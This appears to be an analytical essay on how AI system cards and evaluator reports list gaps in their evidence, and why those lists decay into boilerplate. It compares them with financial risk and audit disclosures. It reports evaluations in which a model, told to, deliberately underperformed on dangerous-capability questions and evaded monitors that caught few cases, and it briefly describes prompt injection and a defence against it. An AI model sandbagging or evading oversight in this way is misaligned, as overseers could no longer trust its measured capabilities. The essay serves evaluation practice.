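A law requiring developers to list missing evidence could still produce uninformative lists. Finance has had this problem for longer. US companies have had to describe their main risks in annual reports since 2005, and UK auditors have had to describe the riskiest parts of their largest audits since 2013. Much of what they write could apply to almost any company. AI developers have hardly begun to list missing evidence, but some of their caveats are already similarly generic.

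### A test for boilerplate

An entry is boilerplate if it would still be true after being copied into a report on another developer's model with the names changed. An official at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, once applied much the same test to a building-materials firm's warning that market conditions might affect the value of its pension assets. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) quotes the official, who called the warning "too broad and generic" and could not see "why such risk would be unique to you and your business".

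The table applies the test to caveats about four recent models. Some of the caveats come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which also includes a statement by UK AISI on how easily people can monitor the model.

| Source | Caveat, in brief | Would it fit another developer's model? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-5, August 2025 | Scores are a lower bound, and other prompts, training or scaffolds could bring out more | Yes |
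| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The same, almost word for word | Yes |
| OpenAI on GPT-5 | Confidence intervals may be too narrow on very small tests, especially when the model nearly always passes or fails | Yes, if the developer used the same method, but readers learn which scores to doubt |
| OpenAI on GPT-5.6 | An apparent decline in one measure rests on 2 to 5 positive cases per data point | No |
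| UK AISI on Astra | It could not complete its tests of monitoring Astra as an agent | No |
| UK AISI on Astra | Limited time reduced the depth of the analysis | Yes |
| METR on Claude Mythos 5 | A more confident assessment would take more time, tests and information | Yes |

Boilerplate can be true and even important. The statement that test scores are lower bounds is true, but readers can't learn from it how much too low Astra's scores might be, or whether the problem has grown since GPT-5.

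Repeated wording also makes changes easy to miss. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI's examples of its elicitation methods included custom training, such as training a version that does not refuse. The matching sentence about Astra lists only scaffolding and prompting. OpenAI may still have used custom training, since neither list claims to be complete. But Astra refused unusually often on some biology tests, so readers had more reason than before to want to know whether OpenAI had used it.

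OpenAI handled those refusals much better elsewhere in the card. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological weapons. Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and partial answer as correct, the score rose to 90%, a difference equivalent to 16 questions. This adjustment puts Astra above the warning level, and it would do the same for Heron. Astra's classification did not depend on this test alone, because Astra had already passed the warning level on a virology test without any adjustment.

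UK AISI's caveat about unfinished tests comes close to a full gap declaration. UK AISI names the missing tests, explains that without them it is less sure whether Astra could get past monitors in practice, and makes no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall. It leaves out only what it would need to finish the tests, such as another two weeks of access.

An entry can pass the test and still be unimportant. OpenAI noted that it had run GPT-5's dangerous-capability tests at a higher verbosity setting than customers could choose, which is specific but probably minor. Some serious gaps apply to every current model, such as the chance that a model recognises when it is being tested. An evaluator should keep those and add details about the model being assessed, such as how often it mentioned being tested and which results are therefore in doubt.

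### Why lists decay

Copying takes very little effort. The working paper *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* reports a conversation with a director at one of the four largest accounting firms. The firm keeps a database of companies' risk disclosures, which its staff consult when they help clients write their own. An AI developer can copy even more easily from its own previous system card.

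Vague wording also seems to be safer in court. US law shields companies' forecasts from some shareholder lawsuits if "meaningful" warnings accompany them, and Congress made clear that boilerplate would not qualify. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) examined 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled on the warnings. Judges were less likely to find warnings inadequate if they were longer and less specific. One judge, ruling in Motorola's favour, remarked that its risk factors ran to more than eight pages. Another approved a company's wording because it was "virtually identical" to text that a higher court had accepted. When judges rejected warnings, it was most often because the company had left out an important risk, so it makes sense for a company's lawyers to write a vague warning that covers everything.

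SEC officials had a similar effect. The researchers studied 33,725 annual observations of companies. In 1,607 of them, the SEC had written to the company to criticise its risk disclosures. Companies whose wording resembled that of others in their industry were less likely to receive such a letter, even though officials complained most often about a lack of detail. This may be because officials who read many similar filings notice the unusual ones. In a sample of 200 letters, officials asked the company to add a risk in 57 and to remove one in only 7.

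These are correlations. A company with ordinary risks might use ordinary wording and also deserve less criticism, and the researchers could not rule this out even after adjusting for several measures of risk. The incentive is still easy to believe, because an official who reads a specific entry knows exactly what to demand before release.

Competitors also read these documents. Hope and colleagues found that companies with more to lose to competitors, measured by research spending, wrote less specific risk disclosures. AI developers depend on research more than most companies do, so they may have the same reason to be vague.

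Finally, under most current AI rules, a developer can release its model whether it lists a gap in the evidence well, badly or not at all, so its staff have little reason to write the entry carefully.

### What specific wording is worth

Hope and colleagues measured how specific a risk disclosure was by counting its names, places, dates, percentages and sums of money as a share of all its words. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" scores higher than the same sentence with "one of our geographic segments" and "one supplier" in place of the names. Across 14,865 annual observations of companies, share prices moved slightly more after more specific reports. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity went with an extra movement of 0.08 percentage points, compared with an average movement of about 4% over the three days measured.

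Their second result is more relevant to gap declarations. Morgan Stanley requires its analysts to give an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of each company alongside their main one. If analysts judge uncertainty well, the companies with the widest ranges should later produce the biggest surprises. Across 627 cases, this held only for companies with highly specific risk disclosures. Specific wording may therefore have helped readers judge how unsure to be, which is the main purpose of listing gaps. But companies that write clearly may also be easier to analyse for other reasons.

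A statement can easily score very well on a count of names and dates without disclosing anything useful. An example is "On 4 March we tested Heron on 40 tasks in Toronto."

Audit reports show how such writing changes over a longer period. Reforms in the UK and elsewhere added "key audit matters", short passages in which the auditor describes the main risks of error in a company's accounts and how the audit dealt with them. In *Extended auditor's reports* (2016), the UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reviewed 278 reports from the second year. It saw a trend towards more detailed descriptions of risk, although auditors were already experimenting less than in the first year.

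*Back to where it started?* (2024) compared UK audit reports over time and found that their wording increasingly resembled that of the previous year's report and of reports on similar companies. This sameness weakened the stock market benefit of precise reporting. *Auditor Materiality in Expanded Audit Reports* (2022) cites a study of more than 3,000 Australian reports in which 70% of companies had the same key audit matters. Some of that overlap is legitimate, because many companies find the same parts of their accounts difficult.

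Researchers disagree about whether the UK reform achieved much. *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) found no significant effect on investors' reactions, audit fees or audit quality in the four years around the change. Compliance Week describes a study by Reid, Carcello, Li and Neal that found significantly better audit quality at no significant extra cost. That study covered new duties for companies' audit committees as well as for auditors, so the committees' duties may explain some of the improvement.

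The best evidence that these reports still contain information comes from *The informational content of key audit matters* (Küster, Steindl and Göttsche, 2025). Goodwill is an asset that companies record when they pay more for a business than its identifiable assets are worth. Küster and colleagues trained a language model on what auditors had written about goodwill to predict which companies would write it down in the following period. Using 6,277 European observations from 2016 to 2021, the model beat chance by 32.7 percentage points.

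Küster and colleagues also found that removing the numbers from the text reduced the model's predictive power by at most 6%, while scrambling the words reduced it by 23%. The most informative passages described how managers and auditors had used their judgment. An AI evaluator might therefore help readers more by explaining why four borderline answers counted as failures than by adding another score.

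Scientists often leave out limitations when they aren't required to include them. In 2007 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis reported that, of 400 papers from prominent journals, only about one in six used any word for a limitation when discussing its own work. Journals have since become stricter.

### A decisive gap among minor ones

Specific entries can still mislead readers if the important one is hard to find or far from the claim it affects. In an example from the Astra card, OpenAI tested whether Astra could underperform without getting caught by telling it to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide what it was doing. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, though it had caught nearly all of them with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch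 it reliably".

This finding is relevant to every capability test in which Astra scored low. But the paragraph of caveats that introduces those tests mentions prompts, further training, longer runs and scaffolds, and leaves out deliberate underperformance. The result also appears in the summary at the front of the card, so OpenAI was not hiding it, but readers have to connect it to the low scores themselves.

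An evaluator who made it would see that only some of OpenAI's verdicts are affected. OpenAI judged that Astra falls below its "Critical" level in biology and below its "High" level in AI self-improvement, and hidden ability could overturn either judgment. Hidden ability could not make the cybersecurity verdict too lenient, because OpenAI already rates Astra as Critical there. The risk may also be modest, because Astra hid its underperformance on these questions only when told to evade the monitor, not when merely told that the monitor existed.

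A long list can also mislead its author. When finding more entries becomes hard, the author may conclude that few remain, as people did in the hindsight experiments.

### Doubts that are easy to refute

An evaluator can look thorough by listing doubts that were never serious. Gohar and colleagues call this "defeater hacking", a term that also covers omitting or misclassifying serious doubts. Suppose the team behind Heron's safety case asks whether a typo in one task confused the model, whether the test computer's clock was wrong, and seven similar questions. The team answers all nine in an afternoon and reports that it has resolved nine of ten doubts, though the serious one, about the 14 refusals, is still unresolved.

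This can happen without dishonesty, because people with a deadline start with the questions they can answer. If they fill in a Defeater Card for each doubt, a reviewer can check the severity they gave it and ask whether the verdict would have changed if a refuted doubt had turned out to be right. A refuted doubt that would not have changed the verdict should not count towards the total.

### Disclosure as a licence to exaggerate

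People who disclose a weakness may feel freer to overstate their case. The best-known evidence is an experiment on conflicts of interest that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005. Participants saw a jar of coins briefly and from a distance, then estimated the coins' value with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When those advisers had to disclose how they were paid, they recommended even higher figures. Participants allowed for the bias, but not by enough, so their estimates were less accurate than when the advisers disclosed nothing.

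The advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate, or they may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. The same researchers found similar effects in later experiments. But Loewenstein and Sunita Sah reported in 2014 that advisers who could avoid the conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it.

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with AI evaluators, and a conflict of interest is different from missing evidence. If the results do carry over, the effect of a gap list should depend on when the developer writes it. If there is still time to test, Heron's developer might run the missing test rather than admit to skipping it. Once the test period has ended, the developer can only admit the gap, and may then feel entitled to claim on page 1 that Heron "cannot hack" because page 60 mentions the refusals. Readers can check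 for this by comparing a report's strongest claim with its list of gaps.

### Gaps that stay open for years

OpenAI included the caveat about lower bounds in August 2025 and again 13 months later, but didn't explain in either card what would allow it to drop the caveat. Possibly nothing would, since behavioural tests cannot set an upper limit on what an uncooperative model can do. An evaluator should label such a limit as permanent. Otherwise it is listed with gaps that somebody could close in a week, and readers get used to the list not changing.

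Other gaps stay open because the tests keep changing. In its GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI forecast how often the model would misbehave in everyday use. By the GPT-5.6 card, it had real data to check the forecast against, but it had changed its simulation method too much for a fair comparison. It promised to prioritize this comparison in future cards. This is a good entry because readers know which check is missing and can look for it in the next card. But a developer that improves its methods with every release could make the same promise indefinitely.

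Running the old and new tests side by side once would prevent this. OpenAI did so with some of Astra's biology tests. It is introducing three new tests and retiring two, whose results it reported a final time.

### Lists that help attackers

A precise account of what nobody has tested can also show attackers where a system is weakest. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for the model to obey. OpenAI explained one of GPT-5's defences against this in detail. After the model has used a connected account, such as a user's email, it can browse only saved copies of web pages, so it cannot send private data to a live site. OpenAI said it had other defences but would not describe them all, because attackers would adapt.

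A developer can usually disclose how large a weakness is without explaining how to exploit it. In another part of the underperformance study, OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on coding tasks and evade detection. The first layer of its production monitoring flagged only 2.1% of the cases. OpenAI published that figure but redacted parts of the example it printed from a related sabotage test. Heron's developer could disclose that some users can get past the model's refusals and share the working prompts only with a regulator or an outside evaluator.

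As with redactions, an outside reader who has seen the full list can check whether security is the real reason for leaving something out.

### Demands for evidence that never end

Evidence can always be more complete, so anyone who dislikes a conclusion can ask for more. Tobacco companies did this for decades to resist the evidence that smoking causes cancer, and a 1969 internal memo at Brown & Williamson described doubt as the company's product. Heron's developer could do the same by refusing to add safeguards until somebody proves that Heron is dangerous. An opponent of the release could also keep adding tests to the list, each reasonable on its own, until the model was obsolete.

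The sensible reply is to ask which result would change the decision. Someone who can't name any result that would change their mind is no longer asking for evidence. On the earlier figures, Heron's elicitation records are worth waiting for if the limit is 5%, but not if it is 20%, because then they could not affect the release.

### Remedies

Financial regulators have already tried versions of several obvious remedies. AI developers and evaluators have tried fewer of them.

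| Remedy | In finance | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rank gaps by their effect on the verdict | Partly tried, through short risk summaries | Proposed, with invented figures |
| Name what would close each gap | Investors have asked for something similar | Tried occasionally |
| Track gaps from one report to the next | Researchers measure repeated wording | Partly tried, through promises and change logs |
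| Have someone else write the list | Tried widely, by auditors | Partly tried, by outside reviewers |
| Fix the consequence in advance | Tried widely, through qualified opinions and disclaimers | Tried for refusals in OpenAI's biology tests, otherwise mostly proposed |

Summarizing a long list of risks may not help readers. The SEC requires companies with more than 15 pages of risk factors to add a two-page summary. In an experiment described in the American Accounting Association's *Connecting the Dots*, 100 private investors read a modified annual report, and a summary of this kind made no difference to them. The summary didn't rank the risks, so a list that put the most consequential gap first might do better. The researchers also designed an alternative that linked each risk to the related figures in the accounts. An AI evaluator could do the same by printing "14 refusals, not retested"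 beside Heron's score of 5.

According to Intelligize's *No CAM Do*, several investors told the US audit regulator that auditors should describe critical audit matters in more specific language and report the outcome of their procedures. Audit teams were spending only 1% to 2% of their hours on these descriptions, so they probably had room to do more.

Software can do some of the tracking. The researchers who studied UK audit reports measured how much each one repeated the last, and the EU's AI Office could run the same comparison on developers' Model Reports. It should look more closely at repeated entries but not take them as proof of laziness, because a gap that has not changed may not need new wording. Beside each repeated entry, the official needs to see the date it first appeared and a note of any work done on the gap since.

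A public change log also helps, and OpenAI keeps one for the Astra card. Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI expanded the card's alignment section to explain, among other things, that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable everywhere. That sentence fails the boilerplate test, but OpenAI also usefully specified which alignment tests it had built after training. The log shows that OpenAI added these qualifications after the release.

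The strongest evidence supports having someone else write the list. Küster and colleagues found that auditors' comments predicted goodwill write-downs significantly better than the companies' own disclosures. Adding the comments to a model that already included those disclosures and the companies' financial data increased its predictive power by about 8%, so the auditors apparently contributed something the companies had not written. The auditors' reports still drifted towards standard wording, however, so using an outside author does not reliably prevent boilerplate. UK AISI's short statement on Astra lists specific gaps but also includes a stock remark about limited time.

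Public praise for useful disclosures might slow the drift into boilerplate. Investors who advise the US audit regulator have twice chosen the three audit disclosures they consider most useful and published their reasons, according to Ho's *PCAOB Advisory Group Report Calls for Improved Critical Audit Matters* (2026). Nobody has shown that this changes what auditors write, but it would be inexpensive to try with AI system cards.

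Fixing the consequence of an entry in advance most directly addresses the complaint that nothing follows from it. OpenAI does this with refusals. It counts each refusal as a success when it calculates the adjusted score, and it had done so in earlier cards, before it knew how Astra would perform. Under such a rule, a developer cannot get a reassuring result by training its model to refuse more. Heron would score 19, above its limit of 10, whatever the developer thought of the 14 tasks.

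The rule has two limitations. Astra refused so many questions on the 60-question test that its true score could be anywhere from 63% to 90%, and only a version that answers them could narrow the range. The rule also covers only refusals. A developer could make a similar adjustment for deliberate underperformance, adding points to every low score when its monitors cannot reliably detect such behavior, but nobody yet has a sound basis for choosing how many points to add.
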